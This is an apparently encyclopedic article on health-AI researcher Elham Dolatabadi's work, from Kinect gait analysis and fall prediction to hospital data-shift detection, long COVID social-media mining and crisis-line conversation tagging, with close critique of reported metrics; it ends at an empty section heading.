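# Elham Dolatabadi: career and research in health AI

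## Engineering training and research on how patients walk

Elham Dolatabadi is a Canadian researcher who applies machine learning to health care. Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. According to Vector Institute's *Elham Dolatabadi*, she is an assistant professor in York University's School of Health Policy and Management, with a cross-appointment in electrical engineering and computer science, and a faculty affiliate of Vector, an AI research institute in Toronto. She also heads York's i4Health Research Lab, according to a speaker biography, Buksa Associates' *Elham Dolatabadi*. Badawi (2025), in *i4Health Research Lab*, lists another cross-appointment at the University of Toronto's Institute of Health Policy, Management and Evaluation (IHPME). Her recent work is on clinical models and language models, but she trained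 as an engineer and spent much of the 2010s measuring how people move.

### Career outline

| Degree or post | Institution | Date |
|---|---|---|
| BSc | K. N. Toosi University of Technology, Tehran | Not published |
| Master of Engineering Science | Western University, Ontario | 2011 |
| PhD | University of Toronto | 2015 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | University Health Network, a Toronto hospital group | After the PhD; years not published |
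| Data scientist | RBC, the Royal Bank of Canada | Between the hospital and Vector posts |
| Staff scientist, later Scientist and Health Lead | Vector Institute | Between RBC and York |
| Assistant professor | York University | By 2024 |

IHPME's staff profile, *Elham Dolatabadi*, lists her degrees. The order of her middle posts comes from IHPME's *Health Services, Systems and Policy Seminar Series*, an undated notice for a talk she gave while at Vector. Her biographies don't date the posts. The best evidence for her dates at York is Ontario's annual disclosure of public salaries, which lists her for 2024 and 2025, according to Sunshine List Stats' *Elham Dolatabadi*. The disclosure covers only people paid above a threshold, so she may have started earlier.

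The seminar notice describes Dolatabadi's doctorate as Bayesian and generative modelling of human gait (the way a person walks), but neither the notice nor the later biographies give a department, thesis title or supervisor. Babak Taati and Alex Mihailidis, of the Toronto Rehabilitation Institute and the University of Toronto, co-wrote the gait papers that followed in 2016 and 2017, which makes them likely supervisors, though this is unconfirmed.

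### The master's thesis

Dolatabadi dates her interest in health to her master's degree in electrical and computer engineering under Serguei Primak. In *On Application of Wireless Sensor Networks for Healthcare Monitoring* (Dolatabadi, 2011), she built a prototype that sent a patient's heart signal to a clinician elsewhere. The patient wore an electrocardiogram (ECG) sensor connected to a small radio node at the waist, which sent the signal to a base station plugged into a computer. A program on the computer filtered out interference, located the spike of each heartbeat, displayed the trace and sent it over the internet to a remote client. She also developed a phone version on a simulated BlackBerry.

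The body absorbs and reflects the signal from a radio worn on it, so the link fades as the wearer moves. The rest of the thesis is about this fading. Dolatabadi took measurements at 2.4 GHz while a person stood, sat and walked, using a grid of 31 points in an office and 36 in a corridor. She recorded the signal strength and the share of data packets that arrived. To find a probability distribution that described the readings, she compared five standard ones using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. She also tried mixtures of up to ten bell curves, and chose a mixture of three to estimate how often the office link would garble data.

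None of this is medical AI in today's sense, but a mixture of bell curves is a generative model, which describes how the data could have arisen and can be used to compute how probable a new observation is. In her doctorate, Dolatabadi applied models of this family to walking.

### How a depth camera measures walking

Gait laboratories usually track reflective markers on the body or have the patient walk over a pressure-sensitive mat. Both are accurate, but the equipment is expensive and takes up space. Dolatabadi's group worked with the Microsoft Kinect, a cheap sensor made for video games. Latorre, Llorens and Colomer explain in *Reliability and comparison of Kinect based methods* that the Kinect estimates the positions of the main joints in three dimensions without markers.

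The second version of the Kinect does this by sending out infrared light and timing its return, which gives a distance for every pixel about 30 times a second. Microsoft's software works out which pixels belong to which part of the body and uses this to place 25 joints. A walk is thus recorded as a sequence of stick figures, one per frame. Five seconds of walking produce 150 frames of 25 joints with three coordinates each, or 11,250 numbers.

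Few of those numbers are informative on their own, so the next step is to reduce them to gait features. The distance between the ankles grows and shrinks as a person walks, and each peak marks a step. The peaks are used to calculate step length, step time and speed. Symmetry is calculated from the difference between left and right steps, variability from the spread from one step to the next, and sway from the path of the trunk. A classifier, a model that assigns a case to one or more categories, then takes either these features or the movement of the joints and returns a label such as "healthy" or "impaired".

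This work depends on the camera locating the joints correctly. In *Concurrent validity of the Microsoft Kinect for Windows v2*, Dolatabadi, Taati and Mihailidis (2016) recorded people simultaneously with a Kinect and with GAITRite, a commercial pressure-sensitive walkway. The two systems agreed when people walked at their usual pace, walked fast, or did a second task while walking, and the researchers concluded that the Kinect was a valid clinical tool. Calling it "clinical" is generous, because the walkers were healthy. Software designed for ordinary bodies might well misplace the joints of someone who drags a foot or uses a walking frame. A separate review of twelve comparisons between the Kinect and laboratory equipment found the sensor valid for only some measures of timing and distance.

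### Telling impaired gait from healthy gait

Results in this field come as a handful of accuracy scores. Precision is the share of a model's flags that are right. Recall is the share of true cases that the model flags. A model can buy either at the expense of the other: flag everyone and recall is perfect, flag only the most blatant case and precision probably is. The F1 score therefore combines them in their harmonic mean,

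F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either is low. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *An Automated Classification of Pathological Gait Using Unobtrusive Sensing Technology*, Dolatabadi, Taati and Mihailidis (2017) used two kinds of classifier to separate healthy walks from those of people with gait problems after stroke. They had presented a shorter version, *Automated classification of pathological gait after stroke using ubiquitous sensing technology*, at a conference in Orlando in 2016.

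A nearest-neighbour classifier does almost no modelling and gives a new walk the label of the most similar stored walks. The alternative was a Gaussian process model, a generative method closer to the subject of her doctorate. Wang, Fleet and Hertzmann (2007) had developed a well-known version at the University of Toronto in *Gaussian Process Dynamical Models for Human Motion*. Their model compresses each pose into a few hidden numbers and learns how those numbers change over time. To classify a new walk, one can fit a separate model to each kind of gait and choose the gait whose model makes the walk most probable.

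At normal walking pace, the nearest-neighbour method reached an F1 above 0.95 and the Gaussian process model an F1 above 0.87. The simpler method's higher score is not very surprising, because the two groups walk so differently that a similar example is usually available. The Gaussian process model is generative, which has the advantage of describing the movement as well as labelling it, but this reduced its accuracy on this task. The task is also easy by clinical standards, since a physiotherapist can usually see without a computer that a patient walks abnormally after a stroke. It would be more useful to know how the gait is abnormal and whether it is improving.

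Clustering comes nearer to that, because it groups cases by similarity without being given the groups beforehand. In another study, Dolatabadi and co-workers clustered the gait of 68 stroke patients, with 20 healthy adults for comparison. The healthy adults were much younger. People walk more slowly and take shorter steps as they age, so the differences between the two groups reflect age as well as stroke, and the patients probably look more impaired than they would beside healthy people of their own age. The age difference has less effect on comparisons among the patients, which are the ones a therapist would use to tailor treatment.

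More recent work no longer uses the hand-picked features. *Deep Temporal Clustering of Pathological Gait Patterns in Post-Stroke Patients* (2025) reports feeding the joint angles over time directly into a neural network, which produced seven groups.

### Compensation during robotic therapy

A stroke often weakens one arm. Patients who exercise it on a rehabilitation robot tend to compensate, as therapists call it, by using muscles that still work, for example leaning forward instead of reaching. Compensation gets the hand to the target but can hold back the arm's recovery, and a robot used without a therapist present will not detect it. In 2012, Taati and co-workers tried to detect it with a depth camera, using seven healthy people who acted out the compensations, and labelled 85.9% of video frames correctly on average.

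The next attempt included patients. In *The Toronto Rehab Stroke Pose Dataset to Detect Compensation during Stroke Rehabilitation* (2018), Dolatabadi, Zhi and colleagues used a Kinect to record 10 healthy people and 9 stroke survivors doing seated exercises on an upper-limb robot. The healthy people also followed a script to simulate common compensations. Two experts marked the compensatory motions in both groups, and the researchers released these markings with the joint positions and the usual clinical scores so that others could test detectors on them.

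Ying Zhi led the companion study, which built such detectors. *Babak Taati*, a University of Toronto faculty profile, lists it under 2017, with Dolatabadi as the fourth of six authors. The team tried a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between categories of posture, and a recurrent neural network, which processes frames in order and so can use the movement before each one. The two performed about equally well. The scores below come from the support vector machine for healthy people and from the recurrent network for stroke survivors.

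| Compensation | AUC, healthy | F1, healthy | AUC, stroke | F1, stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning forward | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Rotating the trunk | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Raising the shoulder | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The F1 score for detecting forward leaning fell from 0.82 in the people who acted it to 0.17 in the people who had the problem. A score that low means that either most of the warnings were false or the detector missed most of the leaning, and either fault would make it unsuitable as an automatic coach.

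The AUC scores look better. For trunk rotation, the AUC is higher in the patients (0.81 against 0.77) even though the F1 is less than half as high, probably because the motion occurs so rarely. A hypothetical detector might catch 75% of true cases and wrongly flag 15% of ordinary frames. If 300 frames in 1,000 show compensation, it raises 225 correct flags and 105 false ones, for an F1 of about 0.71. If only 20 frames do, it raises 15 correct flags and 147 false ones, and the F1 drops to about 0.16, although the detector is just as able to tell the two kinds of frame apart. The healthy participants produced compensations on request, while the patients did so only when their bodies needed to, so a difference of this sort is expected.

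Rarity cannot fully explain the results for leaning forward, because the AUC also fell, from 0.98 to 0.77. Someone acting out a lean probably makes it large and distinct, while a patient's lean may be slight and mixed with other movements. The AUC of 0.27 for shoulder raising is worse than guessing, but with nine patients, that may be due to a few unusual examples.

Nearly all of the team's suggestions for improvement concern the recording rather than the algorithm. They suggest placing the camera directly, adjusting the seat height, fixing the range of motion in advance, making the exercise as hard as real therapy, and filming whole sessions. This focus seems right, since two quite different algorithms failed in similar ways. A different sensor may also help. A system that measures pressure distribution during reaching tasks has since distinguished the same three compensations from normal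 movement with an average F1 of 0.981.

### Falls on a dementia unit

Dolatabadi's other line of work at Toronto Rehab, which needed no script, was a study of falls among people with dementia, with Taati and Andrea Iaboni, a geriatric psychiatrist. In 2018 she was first author of their systematic review of mobility tests as predictors of such falls. Earlier studies had mostly measured speed and step length, often in a laboratory and on a single day, but slow, short steps may show a fear of falling rather than the cause of falls.

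The group therefore mounted a Kinect on a hallway ceiling in Toronto Rehab's 18-bed Specialized Dementia Unit. According to KITE, the hospital's research institute, radio tags ironed into participants' trousers switched the camera on as they passed, so it recorded their ordinary walking repeatedly. The team called the system AMBIENT. UHN Research's *Bringing Falls into View* (2019) puts the recording period at two weeks. The study covered 52 patients, 1,744 walks and 78 falls, or about 34 walks and 1.5 falls per patient.

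Sina Mehdizadeh led the analysis, with Dolatabadi as second author. In the conference version, *Using Kinect Camera To Quantify Gait Variables That Can Predict Falls* (Mehdizadeh, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2019), they computed thirty gait measures and related them to the number of falls using Poisson regression, a method for modelling counts. One gait measure, the margin of stability, was still associated with the number of falls after they added clinical information to the model. The margin of stability is the distance between the body's centre of mass and the edge of the area under and between the feet. A person with a small sideways margin can lose their balance more easily after a stumble or a push.

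The coefficient for the margin was −19.25 (p = 0.007). If the margin was measured in metres, as is usual, each extra centimetre was associated with about 18% fewer falls. More severe psychiatric symptoms were associated with more falls, and a larger number of walks with fewer.

Adding the camera's gait measures to clinical information raised the model's R² (roughly, the share of the variation in falls that it accounts for) from 0.60 to 0.65. Gait measures alone gave 0.22. A standard bedside test of balance was strongly linked to falls in the clinical model (p = 0.0001), but its p-value rose to 0.06 in the combined one, so the camera and the bedside test may be measuring much the same thing. The camera would still be useful, because it can repeat the measurement every day, which staff on a busy ward don't have time to do.

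In the regression, patients on this unit with smaller margins fell more. That is a narrower finding than KITE's suggestion, when it announced the study, that falls "can be predicted, even prevented". Mehdizadeh and colleagues reported how well the model fitted the same 52 people they had built it on, and it could fit new patients much worse, particularly because they had chosen among thirty measures. They counted falls over the whole admission, so an early fall could have changed a patient's walking before the camera recorded it. Agitated patients also tend to get more psychotropic drugs, which could disturb balance, but the team left that for later studies. The margin does not rank people by itself, since the men fell more often than the women even though the women had lower stability and worse symptoms.

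Testing whether the measurements help prevent falls would require a trial in which staff act on them. Iaboni told KITE she was interested in change over time, since a sudden drop in a patient's stability might warn of a fall within the month. The regression compares patients with one another, so it does not test that idea, though a camera that records the same person dozens of times is well suited to doing so. Dolatabadi was first author of a 2019 paper on whether such long-term monitoring is feasible. The group next planned to install AMBIENT on two floors of a long-term care home and to replace the Kinect with ordinary video, so that a residence could use its existing security cameras.

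## Clinical AI and long COVID research at the Vector Institute

The Vector Institute is an independent non-profit funded by the Ontario and federal governments and industry sponsors. By September 2019, Dolatabadi was its "technical AI staff scientist", according to *Tick Identification to Combat Lyme Disease* (Gormely, 2019). She later became Scientist and Health Lead and, according to the Vector Institute, led large projects with hospitals, government and companies. According to her 2025 speaker biography, there were seven such projects, involving over 50 scientists and more than 20 public and private partners. *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), a survey she co-wrote, still listed her at Vector in May 2023. Her long COVID paper listed her at York that September, so she probably changed jobs in 2023.

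In an early project, *A Computer Vision Approach to Combat Lyme Disease* (2020), Akbarian, Cawston and colleagues, with Dolatabadi as last author, built an image classifier to identify blacklegged ticks. An antibiotic can prevent Lyme disease if taken within 72 hours of a blacklegged tick's bite, but Public Health Ontario could take three weeks to identify a tick that someone had sent in. The classifier, built from photographs of 6,294 ticks, was right on 92% of test images, compared with 59% for always answering "not blacklegged". Staff had taken the phone pictures from a fixed height above white paper, so the classifier may be less accurate on photos taken at home. Laboratory technicians were still evaluating a web version in 2020.

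### Predicting deaths in seven hospitals

Data shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can make the model less accurate. A tick on a kitchen table instead of white paper is one example. Hospitals often cause data shift when they replace equipment, order different tests or admit different patients. A change of patients alone can reduce accuracy, as it did when the arm-therapy detectors performed worse on stroke survivors than on healthy people acting out the movements.

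In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied the problem in the records of 143,049 patients who had stayed on general medicine wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Dolatabadi was the last author, a position usually given to the senior researcher. *JAMA Network Open* published the study in June 2025, when she was at York, but the team had analysed the data between January and August 2022.

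Their model used 91 items from the record, including laboratory results, transfusions and imaging reports. Starting 24 hours after admission, it predicted each day whether the patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The team built it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020.

The obvious way to catch a failing model is to watch its accuracy, but here the hospital has to wait up to two weeks to learn whether a prediction was right. The team therefore looked for shift without using outcomes. They put a group of past patients and a group of recent ones through a trained classifier and kept only its output, which reduces dozens of measurements to a score. Then they compared the two sets of scores using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

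MMD² = (average similarity between two past patients) + (average similarity between two recent patients) − 2 × (average similarity between a past and a recent patient)

Similarity is usually 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as the scores get further apart. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, a program shuffles the "past" and "recent" labels many times. The test flags a shift if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one. The team chose this method after testing several on artificial shifts, such as added noise.

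| Change | Did the test flag a shift? | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | No | Little difference |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more strongly at younger ages | Varied with age |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes | −0.05 for patients aged 65 or over |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No | Model transferred |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) | No | Not given |
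| Different number of BNP tests (for heart failure) | Yes | −0.12 for respiratory disease, −0.26 for nervous system disease |
| Different number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) | Yes | −0.12 for respiratory disease, −0.16 for digestive disease |

Replacing the troponin test caused no detectable shift, although it seems the most serious of the laboratory changes. The shifts that were detected came from changes in how often doctors at one hospital ordered the other two tests. These changes happened in 2015 and 2018, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of which happened when. Hospitals would probably warn their software teams about a new test, but few would think to report a change in ordering habits.

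The result for patients under 65 is harder to interpret. When the model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUC for this group rose by 0.07, but its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, fell by 0.26. Like F1, that measure tends to fall when true cases are rarer, so a lower death rate may partly explain the drop.

### Why a detected shift may be harmless

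The test can show that patients' scores have changed, but not whether the scores are wrong. For example, a model might correctly assign a 2% risk of death to patients under 65 and a 10% risk to older patients. If 400 of 1,000 patients are under 65, it predicts 8 + 60 = 68 deaths. The hospital then opens a clinic that attracts younger people, and 600 of the next 1,000 patients are under 65. The model now predicts 12 + 40 = 52 deaths, and 52 patients die. The test would flag a large shift even though every prediction is as good as before.

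If a new treatment halved everyone's risk in the original mix of patients, the test would detect no change, because the patients would have the same ages and receive the same scores. The model would still predict 68 deaths, but only 34 patients would die. The AUC would also stay at about 0.65, because older patients would still be at higher risk. The 2022 paper *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a realistic example in which a model that learned the risk of death from unvaccinated COVID-19 patients would greatly overestimate it after vaccination.

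Subasri and co-workers showed harm separately, by measuring accuracy once they had the outcomes. The test alone is best understood as a reason to check for harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) examine the same distinction for chest X-rays in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*

### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

An earlier study used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto, to test whether monitoring accuracy alone would reveal a change in the data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues published the study, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, in *Nature Communications* on 29 February 2024. Dolatabadi was the sixth of seven authors.

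The team tracked the AUC of a classifier that detects 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They also used MMD tests to check for shifts in a compressed version of the images, in the classifier's output, and in the two together. During the first wave of COVID-19, the AUC hardly moved, but the combined test detected the shift after a delay.

A stable AUC does not prove that the classifier was still adequate. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings it labeled, so its AUC could stay stable even though it could not identify the new disease. A program had extracted the "correct" answers from radiologists' reports, and a shift could affect that program too.

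Checking answers by hand can also miss a rise in errors if the sample no longer matches the hospital's patients. In a simplified version of an example from Kore and colleagues, a model is right for 90% of men and 80% of women, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month because that matches their patients. They find 11 errors in 100 answers. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true error rate rises to 19%, but staff will still find 11 errors per 100 until they change the sample. A shift test would detect the change in patients, so staff would know to update the sample.

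The tests were more sensitive to some changes in the patient mix than to others. With 4,000 images in each group, the combined test flagged a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but the increase had to reach 30% for patients over 65 and 40% for men. With 500 images, it never flagged an increase in men. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The lower sensitivity to increases in older patients is also worrying, since they made up 62% of the people in the study.

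### Repairing a model after release

Subasri and colleagues tried two remedies in the death-risk study. One was to train on more varied hospitals. Using all seven sites raised the AUC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. A model trained only on community hospitals had a slightly larger gain of 0.05 at those hospitals, but results varied too much between hospitals for the difference to mean much. As the team continued training on larger amounts of community data, the model became steadily worse at academic hospitals.

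The other remedy was to update the model whenever the test detected a shift. The team went through the data from March 2019 to August 2020 one day at a time, comparing patients from the latest 14 days with the reference group. The test found no shift across the pandemic as a whole, but this moving window detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown. Updating the model on the previous 60 days of data when a shift appeared worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule.

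It also worked better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic, by a reported 0.44 in AUC, which is hard to believe. Even if the updated model were perfect, the unchanged one would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. On test data from 2019 and 2020, the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the five diagnosis groups the paper describes. The gains from the other remedy are about a tenth as large, so 0.44 may be a misprint for something like 0.044. The claim that updating helped is plausible, but the figure needs clarification before it is used.

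The best threshold for triggering an update was p < 0.01. Over 550 daily tests, that would produce about five alarms even if nothing had changed, and each could trigger an unnecessary update. The study used stored records, so no clinician acted on the predictions and the team could not measure harm to patients, although York University's press release (2025) called these strategies key to mitigating data shifts "and subsequent harms".

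The *MLHOps* survey, on which Dolatabadi was fourth of seven authors, describes the range of options for maintaining a clinical model. The smallest repair is recalibration, which keeps the model and adjusts its scores. In the new treatment example, this would mean halving every predicted risk. A larger repair changes part of the model, and the largest is to train a new one. A hospital can retrain on a schedule, on request, after accuracy falls or after the data shift. A test for data shift cannot be the only trigger, because only a check against outcomes would have caught the effect of the treatment.

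Every update also carries risks. A model trained only on recent patients may lose what it learned from earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on all the data avoids this but takes more computing and can make the model slow to adapt. Khattak and colleagues also warn of feedback loops. If clinicians accept a false alarm and enter the diagnosis in the record, the next version of the model trains on the wrong diagnosis as if it were correct and may raise more false alarms. Sometimes it is safer for the model to make no prediction and leave the case to an expert.

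Developers have generally locked clinical models after the US Food and Drug Administration approves them, and Subasri's team notes that the rules do not clearly define which later changes are allowed.

### Long COVID on Twitter and Reddit

Long COVID, or post-COVID-19 condition, means symptoms that last more than about three months after infection. Doctors were still learning to describe the disease, and hospital records contain only what staff write down. In *Using Social Media to Help Understand Patient-Reported Health Outcomes* (2023), Dolatabadi, Moyano and colleagues therefore looked for patients' own accounts. Dolatabadi was first author, and her co-authors included staff at the drug company Roche, the consultancy Deloitte and TELUS Health.

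The team collected English-language posts from Reddit forums about long COVID and posts with hashtags such as #longcovid. A simple filter kept posts containing "I" or "me", to separate personal experience from news and opinion. A language model called UmlsBERT-Clinical then picked out words for symptoms and conditions, which the team matched to 203 symptoms from a patient-led online survey of 3,762 people. For example, "my tiredness" became "tired" and then "fatigue".

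| | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 466,651 | 191,526 |
| Posts left after the filter | 84,621 | 129,917 |
| Posts with a symptom or condition | 28,202 | 128,820 |
| Terms extracted | 52,806 | 357,887 |
| Terms matched to the survey's list | 26,247 | 209,193 |

On Twitter the filter had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.83, so about a quarter of the posts it kept were not personal accounts. The evidence for the next step, identifying symptoms, is weaker. Four people marked the symptoms in 200 tweets, and UmlsBERT-Clinical's results were closer to theirs than those of two other programs. But the score appears to compare only the number of terms found, so a program that missed "brain fog" and wrongly added "headache" would still have the right total.

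Fatigue was the most common complaint on Twitter, at about 10% of terms, followed by anxiety, shortness of breath, brain fog and depression. The team reports that fatigue also came first on Reddit, but in the printed counts fatigue (3,486) is behind anxiety (3,984) and brain fog (3,521). The Reddit percentages don't match the counts either. *Figure Correction* (Dolatabadi, Moyano and colleagues, 2023) later replaced two Twitter charts but didn't change these numbers.

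The broad pattern agrees with the survey, where fatigue, breathing problems and cognitive trouble were the most debilitating symptoms. This is some reassurance that the method works, though the list of symptoms used for matching also came from the survey. The posts added terms not on that list, including "infection", "pain" and "weight loss". Because the program discards the sentence around each word, "infection" may often refer to the original bout of COVID-19. The Twitter collection begins in August 2019, and posts from before the first known cases must be about something else.

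Dolatabadi and colleagues hoped that social media would reach a more diverse group than the survey's volunteers, but people who post about their illness also choose to take part, and the study does not report their age, income or ethnicity. Of the Twitter terms with a known location, 84% came from the United States or the United Kingdom. The team could not confirm that the accounts belonged to patients, or to real people. Their counts therefore show what English-speaking users wrote about and cannot be used to estimate how common a symptom is among everyone with long COVID.

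### What case reports leave out

Doctors' published case reports at least describe confirmed patients, but they may omit the same social details. In *Academic case reports lack diversity* (2025), Medina Florez, Raza and colleagues, with Dolatabadi as last author, trained a language model to find 26 kinds of information, from age and medical condition to housing and race, in 7,172 reports on long COVID. They then counted these details.

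The model had an average F1 of 0.72 on 208 reports that the team had kept out of training. Existing software had labeled these reports, and the team had added thousands of artificial sentences to them. People had reviewed the labels in only 99 reports, all of which were used for training, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would agree with a human reader. F1 also varied widely, from 0.99 for some race labels to below 0.2 for medical conditions.

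Medical conditions made up 37% of the details found, housing 0.30% and race 0.01%. These are shares of mentions rather than reports, and one report may mention a dozen conditions but the patient's race only once. Race accounted for roughly 140 of about 1.37 million mentions, which could have come from at most about 2% of reports. That supports the team's conclusion, provided the model did not miss many cases. The housing figure is much weaker evidence, because its roughly 4,100 mentions could be spread across more than half of the reports.

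The team also used word lists to test statements about the patients. Of the gender terms the lists could classify, 98.5% contradicted the statement "is female-identifying", which the researchers interpret as a possible sign that women are underrepresented. A figure this extreme more likely reflects a fault in the word matching, especially since the model also recognised gender poorly, with an F1 below 0.40 for one of its two gender labels.

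## AI for youth crisis lines and mental health support

Dolatabadi's mental health research began with private text conversations at Kids Help Phone, a Canadian non-profit that young people can contact at any hour, whereas the long COVID studies used text that patients or doctors had published. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2023) reported Kids Help Phone's partnership with Vector that July. By 2025, the service handled more than 273,000 text conversations a year and had over 1,500 active volunteers, according to Kids Help Phone's *$3.2M Funding Secures AI-Powered Future for Youth Mental Health*.

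After each conversation, the crisis responder (the volunteer or staff member who answered) records which of 19 issues came up, such as suicide, bullying or grief. Kids Help Phone uses the totals to follow trends and report to funders. Tagging adds work after what may have been a distressing conversation, and usually no second person checks the tags.

### Suggesting tags for a conversation

*FAIIR* (Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that suggests the tags. Stephen Obadinma of Queen's University was first author, and Dolatabadi was last author and one of the supervisors. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in 2025. The main scores in Vector Institute's *Transforming Youth Mental Health Support* (2025) match those in the preprint.

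FAIIR combines three copies of Longformer, a language model designed for long texts. The team first hid 15% of the words in each conversation and trained the models to predict them, so that the models learned how young people and responders write to each other. Then the team trained them to predict the responders' tags. It gave the copies slightly different starting points and training settings, and trained two of them on extra examples of rare tags. Combining several models usually helps because some of their mistakes cancel out.

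The team had 703,975 conversations from January 2018 to February 2023. It used 563,180 to build the program (422,385 for training and 140,795 for choosing settings) and the other 140,795 to test it. The conversations came from about 340,000 people, but the data did not show which ones came from the same person. Some people in the test set were therefore probably in the training set too, which may have made the scores slightly too high.

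For each conversation, FAIIR produces 19 confidence scores and suggests every tag whose score passes a threshold. A low threshold raises recall and lowers precision, as two of the tags show:

| Tag | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Caught, per 100 true cases | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 87 | 51 |
| Suicide | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 73 | 24 |
| Physical abuse | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 79 | 160 |
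| Physical abuse | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 63 | 61 |

In the first row, 87 flags are correct and precision is 0.63, so there are about 138 flags, of which about 51 are false. The team chose a threshold of 0.25, which finds 14 more of the suicide conversations than 0.5 does but also raises 27 more false flags. This seems sensible, because a responder who has just finished the conversation can quickly reject a wrong tag but may not think of a missing one. For physical abuse, though, two in three suggested tags are wrong, and responders might start to ignore them.

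Averaged over conversations, FAIIR had a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.64. The team also reports an accuracy of 94%, which is less informative. If a typical conversation has two of the 19 tags, a program that suggests no tags would still be right about the other 17, giving it an accuracy of 89%.

The team then tested FAIIR silently, running it on new live conversations without showing its output to the staff who handled them. On 84,832 conversations from February to September 2023, recall fell only to 0.79 and F1 to 0.62. Some individual tags did worse. Precision for "third party", which covers texters worried about someone else, fell from 0.64 to 0.52. These silent-test figures are based on the assumption that the preprint swapped its results for the two thresholds. As printed, the results show FAIIR catching fewer cases when the threshold is lowered, which is impossible.

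### Agreement with crisis responders

Twelve responders reviewed 40 difficult conversations. For each one, three reviewers saw FAIIR's tags and three did not. The team reports 90.9% agreement between reviewers and FAIIR. FAIIR suggested 165 tags and missed 13, according to the reviewers' majority vote.

The preprint attributes the 90.9% to reviewers who had not seen FAIIR's tags, but it also says they agreed or disagreed with FAIIR's suggestions, which only the reviewers who saw the tags could do. If the figure does come from that second group, it is probably too high, because a plausible tag is easy to accept. Vector Institute reports the same figure for the silent test, which appears to be a mistake.

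In a harder test, experts chose tags without any prompting. Measured against their choices, FAIIR's F1 averaged 0.64, while the original responders' tags scored 0.47. Obadinma and colleagues conclude that experts agree with FAIIR more than with the original tags. However, the researchers had picked some of the 40 conversations because the original tags looked wrong or incomplete, which put the original responders at a disadvantage.

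The claim that FAIIR is unbiased across demographic groups is even weaker. Only 17% of users had answered the optional demographic survey. The fairness test included 5,955 conversations with female users but only 32 with trans female users, 17 with deaf users and 10 with First Nations users. F1 was 0.65 for female users and 0.59 for trans female users. Recall was 0.73 for First Nations users and 0.85 for users of European ancestry, but ten conversations are too few to tell whether that gap is due to chance or is a serious problem.

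The team supports its claim with a t-test comparing the groups' scores with the overall score. Failing to find a difference with a t-test does not prove equal performance, especially when groups are this small. The reported p-value, below 0.001, would normally be evidence of a difference. To show equality, the team would need to set a largest acceptable gap and collect enough conversations to rule out anything bigger.

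FAIIR does not seem to be in use. In May 2025 Vector listed its introduction into frontline work as a future step, and a paper from the same collaboration a year later still describes responders tagging by hand as routine. Since 2018, Kids Help Phone has used a separate AI program to get high-risk texters to a responder within seconds. It is also developing a chatbot that lets trainee volunteers practise on simulated conversations, according to Future of Good's *Kids Help Phone to develop GenAI crisis response training tool*. Because triage is handled separately, a suicide tag that FAIIR missed would mainly affect the records. A missed tag would matter more if Kids Help Phone also used FAIIR for triage, which the team suggests as a possibility.

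### Keyphrases in place of fixed tags

Responders told the FAIIR team that they wanted tags closer to young people's own concerns than a fixed list allows. Badawi, Aitken and colleagues therefore had a large language model (LLM) write up to five short phrases about each conversation (*Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies*, 2026). They used Llama 3, which Kids Help Phone can run on its own computers, so the conversations need not leave the organisation. Abeer Badawi, of York and Vector, was first author of this and three other mental health papers with Dolatabadi in 2025 and 2026.

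Three responders reviewed the phrases for 129 conversations and judged 81% of the phrases accurate. The share was 94% in conversations about suicide but 53% in those about sexism. Some phrases described issues that no tag covered, such as forced marriage, the burden of caring for a relative, and surviving Canada's residential schools for Indigenous children.

The phrases are less useful for counting the old categories. When the team matched them to the 19 tags, the best F1 was 0.49, compared with the 0.71 the team cites for FAIIR. Kids Help Phone would therefore still need tags to compare one year with another.

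Badawi and colleagues also expanded the list to 39 tags and report that Llama 3 assigned them with 96% accuracy. A tag counted as correct only if all three reviewers ranked it among their top two, so no conversation could have more than two correct tags. A program that assigned no tags would therefore be right on at least 37 of the 39 for each conversation, or about 95%.

Another test compared the keyphrase system with an analyst's keyword search for finding conversations on a report topic. For bullying, 14 of the 20 conversations the system selected were relevant, compared with 5 of 20 for the analyst. For body image, the counts were 11 and 8 out of 15. The team reports a recall of 1.00 for both methods, probably because it checked only the conversations each method returned, in which case neither could miss any. Keyphrases seem to produce fewer irrelevant results, but the test does not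 measure how many relevant conversations they miss.

### The case for "co-creators"

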